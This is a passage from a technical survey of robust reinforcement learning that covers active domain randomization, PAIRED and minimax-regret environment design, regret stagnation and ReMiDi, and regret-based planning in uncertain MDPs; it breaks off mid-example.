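The samplers can receive a high score for a setting that isn't difficult. An agent that has mastered LunarLander still uses shorter burns with an engine strength of 20 than with the default of 13, and the discriminator can detect the difference. The score can also be low when a setting is difficult. Early in training, the agent may crash in much the same way at every strength, so the discriminator has little to distinguish the settings by, even though the regret is large at all of them.

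Judging transitions makes false alarms more likely. Firing a stronger engine in a given state leads to a different next state, so a perfect discriminator could detect the change however well the agent landed. Mehta and colleagues expect the two kinds of episode to become harder to tell apart as the agent improves, and their plots of sampling over time are consistent with this. But this may depend on the discriminator, a network with two layers of 128 units, being too weak to detect every effect of the changed physics.

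The method also has no equivalent of the maximin guarantee of a zero-sum equilibrium. The agent maximizes task reward, the samplers maximize recognizability and the discriminator minimizes its classification error. Mehta and colleagues don't prove that training converges or that the resulting policy performs well in any worst case. Even if the agent's episodes became indistinguishable everywhere, this would only mean that every setting scored about −0.69 and the samplers gained nothing by choosing one over another.

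Reviewers have therefore categorized the method differently. Muratore and colleagues list it with adaptive randomization, although they say that adaptive methods need data from the real robot and this one does not. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, call it adversarial. "Adversarial" fits the samplers' role better, as long as it doesn't imply that the samplers minimize the agent's return.

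### Results in simulation

Mehta and colleagues compared active with uniform sampling on three simulated tasks, using five random seeds. In LunarLander, the actively trained agent performed almost as well as one trained on a hand-picked range of engine strengths, 8 to 11. The uniformly trained agent failed with weak engines, as did an agent trained only at the default strength. All the agents could land when the strength was above 12, so active sampling helped only with weaker engines.

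For the first 650,000 training steps, the samplers drew engine strengths almost uniformly. They then concentrated on strong engines, which the agent was handling poorly. By 800,000 steps the agent could land with strong engines, and the samplers then moved to weak ones. A fixed distribution, including the hand-picked one, cannot adapt to the agent's weaknesses as they change.

In Pusher, an arm with three joints pushes a puck to a target, and the two parameters are the puck's friction and damping. Agents trained on values between 0.67 and 1 times the default and were tested on values from 0.5 to 0.67. Lower values make the task harder because the puck keeps sliding after the arm hits it. This happened in only a quarter of the training range, which active sampling favoured. Active sampling beat uniform sampling in all but one test region, and its results varied less between runs. On the hardest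 test setting, the uniformly trained agents learned to push the puck well early in training but later lost the ability.

ErgoReacher is a four-joint arm that has to touch a target. It has eight parameters, two per joint, and it isn't easy to tell which combinations are hard. The test setting was outside the training ranges and made the motors so weak that the arm could sink into a position it couldn't lift itself out of. Active sampling again gave better and more consistent results.

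In all these comparisons, both methods train for the same number of steps in randomized environments. Active sampling also runs an episode in the reference environment for every training episode, so it uses roughly twice as much simulation. A uniform baseline with the same total amount of simulation would have been a stricter test.

### Transfer to real robot arms

Mehta and colleagues then ran the trained policies on real, inexpensive robot arms without further training. One arm reached for targets under different torque limits, and the other pushed a puck under different levels of friction. Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues (2020) report in *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* that the experimenters lubricated the table to reduce friction and wrapped the puck in paper to increase it.

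For each method, five policies trained from different seeds each attempted 25 random goals, giving 125 trials per setting. Active sampling performed at least as well as uniform sampling, with less spread, but Mehta and colleagues report the results only as plots. The evidence is also weaker than 125 trials would suggest, because repeated trials of one policy only show how good that policy is. The reliability of the training method depends on differences between policies, and there were only five. The tests did use physical hardware, which the original RARL experiments did not.

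### Collapse onto impossible settings

Mehta and colleagues originally let the engine strength in LunarLander vary from 6 to 20. Below about 8, the task is almost impossible because the lander hits the ground too fast whatever the agent does. The samplers concentrated on these weak engines, and the agent learned a useless policy. Training worked only after the researchers inspected the simulation and raised the lower limit to 8.

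The reward causes this collapse because crashes are easy to distinguish from normal landings, so hopeless settings score well. An ordinary hard setting scores lower once the agent masters it, but the agent can never master a hopeless one, so its score stays high. Uniform sampling would have wasted about 14 per cent of episodes on strengths below 8 but left 86 per cent for useful practice. Sampling by regret would give these strengths little weight. Active domain randomization behaves here like a maximin adversary, which can also fill training with unsolvable mazes.

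Mehta and colleagues count the episode as an advantage because the lopsided samples revealed a bad range before anyone tried the policy on a robot. That is fair for one parameter, where a histogram shows the problem. With eight interacting parameters, the impossible region might be a combination of torques and damping that no single histogram reveals. Someone would also have to work out whether the samplers had found an impossible setting or only a hard one, because the score does not distinguish them. Curtis and colleagues conclude more generally that adversarial samplers, including this one, typically assume that every sampled environment is solvable.

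A follow-up by some of the same researchers replaced the discriminator with a race between two copies of the agent. In Raparthy and colleagues' method, a copy called Alice moves around in the reference environment and stops at some state. The other, Bob, must reach the same state in a randomized environment. The samplers and Alice receive

v · max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the times the two take and v is a scaling constant. When the friction range for a simulated pushing task included physically unstable values, the samplers stayed away from them, while uniform sampling did not.

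The formula doesn't explain why, because Alice never acts in the randomized environment, so an impossible setting in which Bob runs out of time can earn the largest reward. The good behaviour in this experiment may have come from how training progressed, and it may not carry over to other tasks. A more direct remedy would be to check whether any agent can succeed in the proposed environment itself. On the real pushing robot, the new method beat the other baselines but not the original active method. Raparthy and colleagues call that comparison temporary because they could not return to the laboratory to repeat the earlier tests under the same conditions.

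### The comparison with adversarial forces

Mehta and colleagues claim two advantages over RARL. Their method avoids a zero-sum game, which is known to make training less stable. Their samplers and discriminator can also help train a new agent, whereas a fully trained RARL adversary would overpower it.

"Active Domain Randomization" tested reuse in LunarLander by keeping the trained samplers and discriminator and restarting with an untrained agent. The new agent generalized even better than the original, though it learned the default setting more slowly. The paper did not run RARL on any of its tasks, so both claims about RARL's weaknesses rest on argument and earlier work. The collapse at low engine strengths also shows that an opponent can overpower the agent even without a zero-sum game. In the successful runs, a range that contained only solvable settings protected the agent.

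### The other ADR

Mehta and colleagues abbreviate their method to ADR. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) uses the same abbreviation for OpenAI's *Automatic* Domain Randomization, which works almost in the opposite way. It starts from one environment, calibrated to the physical robot, and widens the parameter ranges as the agent improves. From time to time it fixes one parameter at the edge of its current range and measures performance there. It moves the edge outwards if average performance is above an upper threshold, and back in if the average is below a lower threshold.

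Active domain randomization searches a fixed range for settings that are difficult for the agent, while OpenAI's method widens the range only as long as the agent performs well at its edges. OpenAI's method therefore avoids going far into impossible settings, because performance drops first. Its drawbacks are that it checks one parameter at a time and spends much of its training at the edges. According to *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023), edge cases took up half the training time in OpenAI's original implementation.

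Tiboni and colleagues' related method, DORAEMON, makes the training distribution as broad as possible while keeping the agent's estimated success rate above a chosen level. If the rate drops too far, the distribution can shrink again. The method needs a definition of success but no extra episodes to test the edges of the distribution. A robot arm trained this way could push a box whose weight, centre of mass and friction were unknown.

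Both methods describe each parameter separately, which works poorly when a high mass is manageable only with high friction. Curtis and colleagues' method, GoFlow, uses a neural network that can represent such combinations, and rewards it for high returns and broad coverage. They compared it in simulation with uniform sampling, OpenAI's method, DORAEMON and another learned sampler, choosing wide ranges with many infeasible settings. GoFlow matched or beat them all in the share of the range where the agent succeeded, and transferred better to a real robot inserting gears. However, its results varied more, because training the sampling network is sometimes unstable. The comparison does not include Mehta and colleagues' method, so it cannot show how much worse active sampling would have done on those ranges.

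### Simulator randomization in 2025 and 2026

Most recent robot projects still choose the randomization ranges by hand and keep them fixed. *SSR* (2026), on humanoid robots crossing difficult terrain, draws ground friction uniformly between 0.2 and 1.25 and adds between −2 and 12.5 kilograms to the robot's base. Zeng and colleagues use 0.3 to 1.6 for static friction and draw the physical parameters only once, at the start of training. For a robot hand that manipulates objects, *GOTT* (2026) redraws every physical parameter uniformly at each reset, with object masses between half and three times their nominal value. The motor settings vary around values measured on the physical hand.

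Some projects adapt the difficulty of one part of the environment. *Push the Limit* (2026), which trains a full-sized humanoid to sprint, keeps the physics ranges fixed but makes the terrain progressively harder. *Isaac Lab* (2025) supports both ordinary randomization and automatic adjustment based on the agent's performance. Its documentation uses "ADR" to mean OpenAI's method, automatic domain randomization.

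*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, finds that randomization ranges are still set largely by trial and error. One newer option is to have a language model write them, as in the system DrEureka, which matched ranges designed by people. Another is to improve the simulator, often by training a network on measurements of the real motors, and randomize only what remains uncertain. He and Xu also describe policies that infer the physics from recent experience.

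The value of domain randomization varies by task. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained with and without it performed about equally well in simulation, and randomizing the motor gains brought no clear benefit on the real robot. The simulated result is weak evidence about transfer, which is the purpose of randomization, but it suggests that training for robustness need not reduce performance much.

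Learned samplers are in use, mostly in research on sampling and in fields other than walking robots. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares DORAEMON with uniform sampling for laser control, on the grounds that narrow hand-set limits hinder generalization and wide ones reduce performance. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a heating and cooling controller with a learned distribution that expands as the policy improves. None of these robot or control projects uses Mehta and colleagues' discriminator. The samplers that have been adopted widen the training distribution as the agent succeeds, so they depend less on someone knowing in advance which settings are solvable.

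## PAIRED: an adversary rewarded for regret

Active domain randomization filled LunarLander training with hopeless engine strengths because its samplers' reward did not depend on whether any policy could land. PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, brings this into the reward by training a second agent in the same environments. Like Pinto and colleagues, Dennis and colleagues call the main agent the protagonist, π_P. The second agent is the antagonist, π_A. Where a maximin adversary receives −V(π_P, θ), the PAIRED adversary receives

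V(π_A, θ) − V(π_P, θ)

If the antagonist played perfectly at θ, its return would be V*(θ), and this difference would be the protagonist's regret. But the antagonist is still learning, so the difference is only an estimate of the regret.

### One training round

The main test task is a grid maze in which θ sets the agent's starting cell, the goal and the positions of the walls. Both agents see only a small area around themselves, and their recurrent networks carry information from one step to the next. All three players start with random weights. Each round then runs as follows:

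1. The adversary builds a maze one object at a time. It places the starting position, then the goal, then the wall blocks.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in that maze, separately.
3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist update their policies to raise this number, and the protagonist updates its policy to lower it.

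Suppose the antagonist's four episodes return 0, 0.6, 0 and 0.8, and the protagonist's return 0, 0, 0.4 and 0. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, whereas the difference between the two averages is 0.25. Using the best episode makes sense because a single success proves that the maze is solvable. Dennis and colleagues found that it also made the adversary's reward less noisy. The estimate tends to be positive even when the agents are equally good but erratic. If each solves a maze half the time for a return of 1, the expected estimate from four episodes is about 0.44. This is closer to the true regret of 0.5 than the expected difference between their averages, which is zero.

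The antagonist's return doesn't depend on what the protagonist does, so in a given maze the protagonist lowers the regret by raising its own return. The antagonist raises the regret by raising its own return. Both agents can therefore train on the ordinary maze reward while only the adversary trains on regret. In the maze task, this led to more complex behaviour than training the two agents on regret, possibly because subtracting the other agent's score adds noise to the reward.

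### Why impossible mazes earn nothing

The maze reward includes a bonus for speed. An agent that reaches the goal at step M, out of a limit of T steps, receives 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and an agent that never arrives receives 0. With a limit of 100 steps, and an antagonist that takes the shortest route whenever there is one, the adversary's reward for four different mazes is:

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Adversary's reward |
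|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 steps to the goal, protagonist fails | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 10 steps to the goal, protagonist fails | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 10 steps to the goal, protagonist succeeds | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |

A maximin adversary would get the same reward for the first three mazes, because the protagonist scores 0 in all of them. Its reward doesn't favor solvable mazes, and walling off the goal is the only choice that still holds the protagonist to 0 as it learns. The PAIRED adversary gets no reward for walling off the goal, because the antagonist can't reach it either.

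The speed bonus also makes the easiest unsolved maze the most rewarding for the adversary. The blog post *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) explains this with a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that always scores zero. The regret then equals the antagonist's return, which is higher when the goal is closer. Once the protagonist has learned the 10-step maze, that maze gives the adversary no reward and the 50-step maze becomes the better choice, so the mazes gradually get harder. If every success gave a return of exactly 1 with no discounting, both unsolved mazes would give the adversary a reward of 1, and it would have no reason to start with the easy one.

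This curriculum depends on the antagonist staying somewhat ahead of the protagonist. If neither agent can solve the 50-step maze, the adversary gets a reward of 0 for it, just as it does for the maze with no route to the goal.

### Decision rules as ways of choosing environments

Dennis and colleagues describe domain randomization, maximin training and PAIRED with a single device, the environment policy Λ. It assigns to each policy π a probability distribution over environments, Λ(π). The score of π is its average return in the environments assigned to it:

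score(π) = E[V(π, θ)], with θ drawn from Λ(π)

For domain randomization, Λ(π) is uniform for every policy π, so the score is Laplace's average. For maximin, Λ(π) puts all the probability on the environment where π does worst, so the score is π's lowest return.

Minimax regret is harder to express in this form, because placing each policy in the environment where its regret is largest can produce the wrong ranking. In the two-by-two table from the introduction, policy A would go to θ₁ and score 0, while policy B would go to θ₂ and score −1, so A would rank first, as it does under maximin. The solution is to mix the regret-maximizing environment with a baseline distribution, using different weights for each policy, so that policies with lower maximum regret score higher. Policy A still scores 0 because it returns 0 everywhere, but the weights can give B any score from −1 to 100, so B can rank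 first.

The paper's general result is that, in a finite problem with deterministic policies, every ranking of policies that meets two mild conditions has an environment policy Λ that reproduces it. The ranking must put one policy above another if the first's worst return beats the second's best, and it must treat two policies as equal if both return the same fixed amount in every environment. The proof works because Λ can set a policy's score anywhere between its lowest and highest return. Choosing a decision rule is therefore nearly the same problem as choosing how to generate environments. But almost any sensible rule meets these conditions, so the result gives no reason to prefer minimax regret.

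### Theorem 1: success wherever success is possible

The reason to prefer it comes from a theorem about tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Let successful returns lie between S_min and S_max, and failing returns between F_min and F_max. The gap between the two classes is C = S_min − F_max. Dennis and colleagues assume that:

- every achievable return is either a success or a failure, and every success is worth more than every failure, so C is positive;
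- the spread among successes, S_max − S_min, is smaller than C;
- the spread among failures, F_max − F_min, is smaller than C;
- a single policy, π*, succeeds in every environment where any policy can succeed.

Under these conditions, every minimax-regret policy also succeeds in every environment where success is possible.

In a solvable environment π* succeeds, so its regret is at most the spread among successful returns. In an unsolvable environment every policy fails, so the regret of π* is at most the spread among failing returns. Both spreads are smaller than C, so the largest regret of π* is below C. A minimax-regret policy has the smallest possible largest regret, so its largest regret must also be below C. If such a policy failed in a solvable environment, its return would be at most F_max while the best return is at least S_min, so its regret would be at least C, which is a contradiction.

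Both payoff tables from the introduction meet the conditions if success means a return from 75 to 100 and failure means a return from −1 to 0. Returns then vary by at most 25 among successes and 1 among failures, and the gap between the lowest success and the highest failure is 75. In one table, maximin selects a policy that fails where it could have succeeded, and in the other, Laplace's rule does.

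The maze task, however, violates the condition on successes. The return for reaching the goal ranges from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of almost 0.9, while the slowest success returns only 0.1 more than a failure. A policy that solves the 10-step maze in 80 steps and the 50-step maze in 60 returns 0.28 and 0.46, so its regrets are 0.63 and 0.09. Another policy solves the short maze in 10 steps and fails the long one, with regrets of 0 and 0.55. Minimax regret selects the second policy, because its maximum regret is 0.55 rather than 0.63, even though it fails a maze that the first policy solves. A policy that solved every maze by the shortest route would have no regret and would be selected anyway, but an agent that sees only its surroundings often has to explore, which lengthens its route.

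The theorem also assumes that a policy either succeeds or fails in a given environment, but a randomized policy can succeed in some episodes and fail in others. In the two-by-two table, the randomized minimax-regret policy plays A with probability 1/101, and A fails in θ₁. When the environments are deterministic, the same proof limits how often such a policy can fail. A policy that fails with probability q in a solvable environment has a regret of at least qC there, so q can't exceed the larger of the two spreads divided by C. In this table the only successful return is 100, so the limit is 1/100.

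### Theorem 2: what PAIRED finds at equilibrium

Theorem 2 shows that the protagonist in PAIRED plays a minimax-regret policy under two assumptions. The three players must be in a Nash equilibrium. The antagonist and the adversary must also be a joint best response to the protagonist, meaning that no other combination of antagonist policy and environment would give a larger difference in return.

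The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as a single player who picks the pair (π_A, θ). This makes the game a two-player zero-sum game, so by the minimax theorem the protagonist's equilibrium strategy minimizes its opponent's maximum payoff. At any θ, the opponent's payoff is highest when the antagonist earns V*(θ), so the protagonist minimizes its maximum true regret.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium isn't enough, because the antagonist and the adversary may fail to coordinate. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist can solve only short mazes, and the adversary builds only short mazes. The adversary gains nothing by building a long maze, since the antagonist would fail in it too, and the antagonist has no reason to learn to solve long mazes because it never meets one. They would gain only if both changed at once. Without assuming that the two coordinate, Dennis and colleagues prove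 only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

When no single policy is best everywhere, the joint assumption also requires the antagonist and the adversary to randomize together over pairs, such as B with θ₁ and A with θ₂ in the two-by-two table. If the antagonist were one fixed policy, the protagonist could copy it and reduce the difference to zero. At an equilibrium that satisfies the theorem, no regret would then remain in any environment, which is impossible without a policy that is best everywhere. PAIRED's antagonist is a single network with the same kind of observations as the protagonist, so it cannot coordinate with the adversary in this way.

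### The guarantee for replayed environments

A similar guarantee holds without a trained adversary. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates environments at random, scores each one by how much the agent could still learn there, and stores the best for repeated use. The "levels" in its name are environments. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, analysed a version that scores environments by regret. Suppose that a share p of training uses replayed environments with the highest regret, the rest uses random ones, and all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. At a Nash equilibrium, the policy's largest regret is then at most

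2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

above the lowest possible value. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the excess is at most 0.2 when p = 0.9. When p = 0.5 the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret could not exceed 1 anyway.

The excess disappears when p = 1. Jiang and colleagues therefore proposed robust PLR, which still runs the agent in random environments to score them but updates the policy only on replayed ones. At equilibrium this gives an exact minimax-regret policy if replay selects the environments with the highest regret. The same result holds if PAIRED's adversary, rather than a random process, generates the environments.

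### Equilibrium is an assumption

None of these theorems shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still states the guarantee only for the case where it does. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that PAIRED is unlikely to converge. Dennis and colleagues' analysis assumes a finite list of policies that the players can mix freely, but actual training adjusts the weights of neural networks, for which the minimax theorem does not generally hold.

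Monette and colleagues describe their method as the first in the field with a convergence proof. Their adversary assigns probabilities to a fixed, finite set of environments and gets a bonus for spreading the probability out. This gives the adversary a single best response to any policy, which makes the game much easier to analyse. Because the agent is a neural network, the proof shows only that training finds a policy that small changes to the weights cannot noticeably improve. The proof doesn't cover the version they used in practice, which replaces environments during training and often scores them by something other than regret.

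PAIRED can fail badly in practice. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies a car-racing task in which the adversary designs a track by placing 12 control points. Early tracks exploited the protagonist's weaknesses so heavily that it never recovered. After about two million steps the tracks became much simpler, but the antagonist kept winning. After five million the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist found easy, although both had trained on the same data with the same algorithm. The adversary had no incentive to design different tracks, because its reward favours easy tracks that only the antagonist can drive.

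The adversary is also hard to train. In the maze task it must set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward, and Mediratta and colleagues found that it often settled on a narrow range of designs too early. Their remedies include a bonus for varied choices and training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist.

Training may not need to reach an exact equilibrium, though. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent can observe θ, any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum also has an average return within ε of the best achievable, whatever the distribution over the same environments. The result also holds for an imperfect adversary, but the bound loosens in proportion to the adversary's error. When the agent can't observe θ, the bound must also include the regret that no single policy can avoid.

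### Regret that no policy can remove

Unavoidable regret causes a problem even when training does reach an equilibrium. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with T-mazes, in which the agent turns left or right at a junction. One turn leads to the goal and a reward of 1, and the other gives a reward of −1. The agent can't see which side the goal is on. The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent can tell these apart from T-mazes, and one policy can solve all the ordinary mazes.

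An agent that turns left with probability q has an expected return of 2q − 1 when the goal is on the left. The best achievable return is 1, so its regret is 2 − 2q. When the goal is on the right, its regret is 2q. The larger of these is smallest at q = 0.5, where both equal 1. In an ordinary maze the regret is at most 0.9, even if the agent never moves. Two very different policies therefore have the same largest regret:

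| Policy | Goal on the left | Goal on the right | Ordinary mazes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at random, never solves a maze | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Turns at random, solves every maze | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both are minimax-regret policies. At equilibrium the adversary chooses each of the two T-mazes half the time, so the agent trains only where it has nothing left to learn and never practises the ordinary mazes, where it could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Theorem 1 doesn't apply here because no single policy succeeds in both T-mazes.

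Smaller rewards and penalties in the T-mazes would reduce the problem but not remove it. If the T-mazes gave rewards of 0.4 and −0.4, their unavoidable regret would be 0.4, and the adversary would at first earn more from ordinary mazes. That advantage would disappear once the agent solved about 56 per cent of the ordinary mazes, because regret there would also have fallen to 0.4. In general, minimax regret guarantees only that regret in every environment is at most the smallest achievable maximum.

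Hidden parameters cause a related problem when some of their values are more common than others. If the goal is on the left in nine T-mazes out of ten, always turning left earns an average return of 0.8, while turning at random earns 0. A regret-maximizing adversary shows both versions equally often, so the agent never learns the true odds. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) corrects for this by matching the training data to the true distribution of the hidden parameters. The correction requires knowing that distribution, and Beukman and colleagues note that it also assumes the adversary keeps proposing every environment that occurs in reality. In their example, the adversary stops proposing ordinary mazes.

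### Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret

Beukman and colleagues' refinement keeps minimax regret as the main goal and uses the other environments to choose among the tied policies. They call it Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, or BLP. It works as follows:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax-regret game, and note which environments the adversary uses.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in those environments.
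3. Remove those environments and solve the game again over the rest, changing the policy only where its behaviour is not yet fixed.
4. Repeat until no environments remain.

In the example, the agent's random turn in the T-mazes can no longer change after the first round. Only ordinary mazes remain for the next round, and the agent can still learn them because they look different to it. Its regret in the ordinary mazes falls to 0, while its regret in the T-mazes stays at 1.

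Further rounds never increase the policy's largest regret. Regret in the removed environments stays the same because the policy's behaviour there is fixed. In the remaining environments, the largest regret can't rise because the agent could always keep its previous policy. In every situation it can reach, the resulting policy also acts optimally for some belief about which environment it is in, and it updates that belief by Bayes' rule wherever possible.

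Having the agent minimize its largest regret afresh after each observation can undo the original guarantee. Beukman and colleagues describe an agent that must bet 100 dollars on which of two environments it is in, after seeing a signal that is right 99 per cent of the time. Trusting the signal has an expected return of 98 in both environments, so its regret is 2. Both environments are still possible after the signal, and an agent that recalculates at that point doesn't take into account how likely each one is. It therefore minimizes its largest regret by betting at random, which has a regret of 100.

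### ReMiDi and its results

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) puts this into practice. In the main experiments, it builds on robust PLR but fills several stores of environments one after another. It rejects an environment if the agent's whole episode there would look the same as an episode in an environment from an earlier store. A single network learns throughout and updates only on the parts of an episode that the agent can distinguish from earlier environments. This only approximately preserves what the agent learned before.

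A game with 64 levers shows the effect. The right lever pays 1 and any other pays −1. In half of the generated environments the agent can see which lever is right. In the other half it can't, and the payoffs are ten times as large. Guessing when the answer is hidden has a regret of about 19.7, while choosing wrongly when it is visible has a regret of only 2. Robust PLR therefore trained almost entirely on environments with hidden answers and failed when the answer was visible. Both Robust PLR and ReMiDi were right about once in 64 attempts when the answer was hidden, but ReMiDi chose correctly every time it was visible.

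In the maze version, robust PLR trained the agent almost exclusively on T-mazes, and the agent did poorly on ordinary test mazes. The agent trained with ReMiDi did much better. When the adversary could blindfold the agent instead, robust PLR trained it mostly on blindfolded mazes, but it still solved many of the test mazes, so training on environments with unavoidable regret doesn't always lead to a bad policy.

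Beukman and colleagues also tested simulated robots. The robots either had to walk while the environment altered their motor commands or had to guess a hidden action, with a very large reward or penalty depending on the guess. The table gives walking returns without disturbances, averaged over ten seeds. The maximin version of PLR replays the environments where the agent's return is lowest.

| Robot | Robust PLR (regret) | PLR (maximin) | ReMiDi |
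|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 ± 2 | −49 ± 4 | 257 ± 35 |
| HalfCheetah | −19 ± 14 | −16 ± 3 | 321 ± 16 |
| Hopper | 67 ± 19 | 86 ± 15 | 193 ± 2 |
| Walker | 126 ± 68 | 148 ± 67 | 344 ± 21 |

The maximin version fails for much the same reason as robust PLR, since wrong guesses produce the lowest returns as well as high regret. These comparisons omit domain randomization, which would have been a useful baseline. In the maze and lever tasks, the agent could still improve on half of the randomly generated environments, so uniform sampling would have kept training it on them.

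These tasks deliberately contain a lot of unavoidable regret. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well in all the environments. Imperfect estimates of regret also help prevent stagnation. If PAIRED's antagonist always turns left in a T-maze, the protagonist can learn to do the same, and the estimated regret falls to zero in both versions. Better estimates would therefore make stagnation more likely. ReMiDi has to know which episodes are possible in each environment. This was easy to compute in the test tasks, but in more complex ones the agent would probably need a learned model to estimate it.

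## Minimax regret with a known uncertainty set

PAIRED needs an antagonist because it has no direct way to find the best achievable return in a maze. A planner that knows the transition probabilities of every candidate model can compute that return, V*(θ), exactly for any model θ by dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. If the planner solves a robust MDP for minimax regret instead of maximin, any extra difficulty must come from the objective, because there are no regret estimates or unstable training. The extra difficulty is considerable, since minimax regret remains computationally hard even under rectangularity, the independence assumption that makes maximin planning efficient.

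### From uncertain rewards to uncertain transitions

Early work fixed the transition probabilities and let only the rewards vary. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) describes the problem as a game in which the planner picks a policy, and an adversary then picks the feasible reward function for which that policy falls furthest short of the optimal one.

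This game is simpler when the transitions are fixed. Let f(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's return is the sum of f(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, and f does not depend on the rewards. For a fixed policy, regret is a maximum of linear functions of r minus another linear function, so it is convex in r. Over a set with flat sides, it is therefore largest at a corner. If the set has few corners, the planner can compute the optimal return at each and find the best f with one linear program. But if each of 20 rewards can lie anywhere in an interval, the set has 2²⁰ corners, just over a million.

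Xu and Mannor also studied uncertain rewards in 2009, and later work credits them with showing that a minimax-regret policy may have to randomize. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives either 0 or 1. Each has a largest regret of 0.5, but choosing between them with a fair coin flip reduces the largest expected regret to 0.25. The coin flip doesn't help under maximin, because always taking the first action gives the highest worst-case reward.

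When transitions vary as well, f changes from model to model and the linear program no longer works. Ahmed and colleagues (2013) represented this uncertainty as a finite list of complete MDPs. They could find the best deterministic policy with a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, but this was too slow for large problems. Their faster substitute, cumulative expected myopic regret, adds up how far each action's immediate reward falls below the highest available. It ignores later consequences, so an action with the highest immediate reward adds no regret even if it leads to a dead end.

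### Regret against a baseline policy

A company that already has a working policy may care less about the best achievable return than about not doing worse than it does now. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore replaced the optimal policy with the company's current one, π_B:

max_π min_θ [V(π, θ) − V(π_B, θ)]

The result cannot be negative, because keeping π_B gives 0. The solution is therefore at least as good as the baseline in every model of the set.

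Both returns in this formula come from the same model. A common safety test instead compares the new policy's lowest return with the baseline's highest, which can occur in different models. In an example from the paper, the baseline returns 2 in one model and 1 in the other, so it fails the test even against itself. The same example shows why randomizing helps. One alternative improves on the baseline by 1 in the first model and by 0 in the second, while another does the reverse. Neither guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected improvement of 0.5 in either model.

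Petrik and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard even when the uncertainty is separate for each state and action, so no known algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the length of its input. They also note that the problem is easy if the planner knows the transitions of the baseline's own actions exactly. The baseline's return is then the same in every model, and subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the problem reduces to ordinary maximin planning. Their approximate algorithm assumes the planner has this knowledge, which is often reasonable because a company's data usually comes from running its current policy.

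### The regret Bellman equation

In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) went back to comparing each policy with the optimal one for each model. They looked for a way to compute regret one step at a time, as dynamic programming does with return. Their equations use costs in tasks that end at a goal, but the derivation is the same for discounted rewards.

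In a single model, the loss from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards is

gap(s, a) = V*(s) − [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)]

where V*(s) is the highest return achievable from state s and the sum is over next states s′. The gap is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The return of policy π from state s, written V^π(s), satisfies the Bellman equation, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted return expected from the next state:

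V^π(s) = Σ π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)]

where the outer sum is over actions. Writing V^π(s′) as V*(s′) − reg(s′) and subtracting both sides from V*(s) gives

reg(s) = Σ π(a | s) [gap(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) reg(s′)]

This is the regret Bellman equation. It has the same form as the Bellman equation for return, with the gap in place of the reward, so a policy's regret is the expected discounted sum of its gaps. Unlike myopic regret, the gap includes an action's future consequences, because it contains V*(s′).

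For a set of models, Rigter and colleagues proposed choosing the worst model separately at each step:

reg(s) = min_a max_θ [gap_θ(s, a) + γ Σ P_θ(s′ | s, a) reg(s′)]

Maximin planning uses a similar recursion, in which nature picks the transition probabilities that give the lowest return from each state. Rigter and colleagues claimed that their recursion gives exact minimax regret when uncertainties are independent between state–action pairs, as (s,a)-rectangularity requires. Rigter (2022) withdrew the claim in the doctoral thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

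### Why the recursion fails

A two-step problem without discounting shows the error. At the start the agent can go left, to a state worth either 0.9 or 0.4, or right, to a junction. There it can take a sure 0.6 or a gamble that leads to a state worth either 1 or 0. The two unknown values are independent, so there are four models. The table gives the regret of each deterministic policy, with the values of left and the gamble in the column headings.

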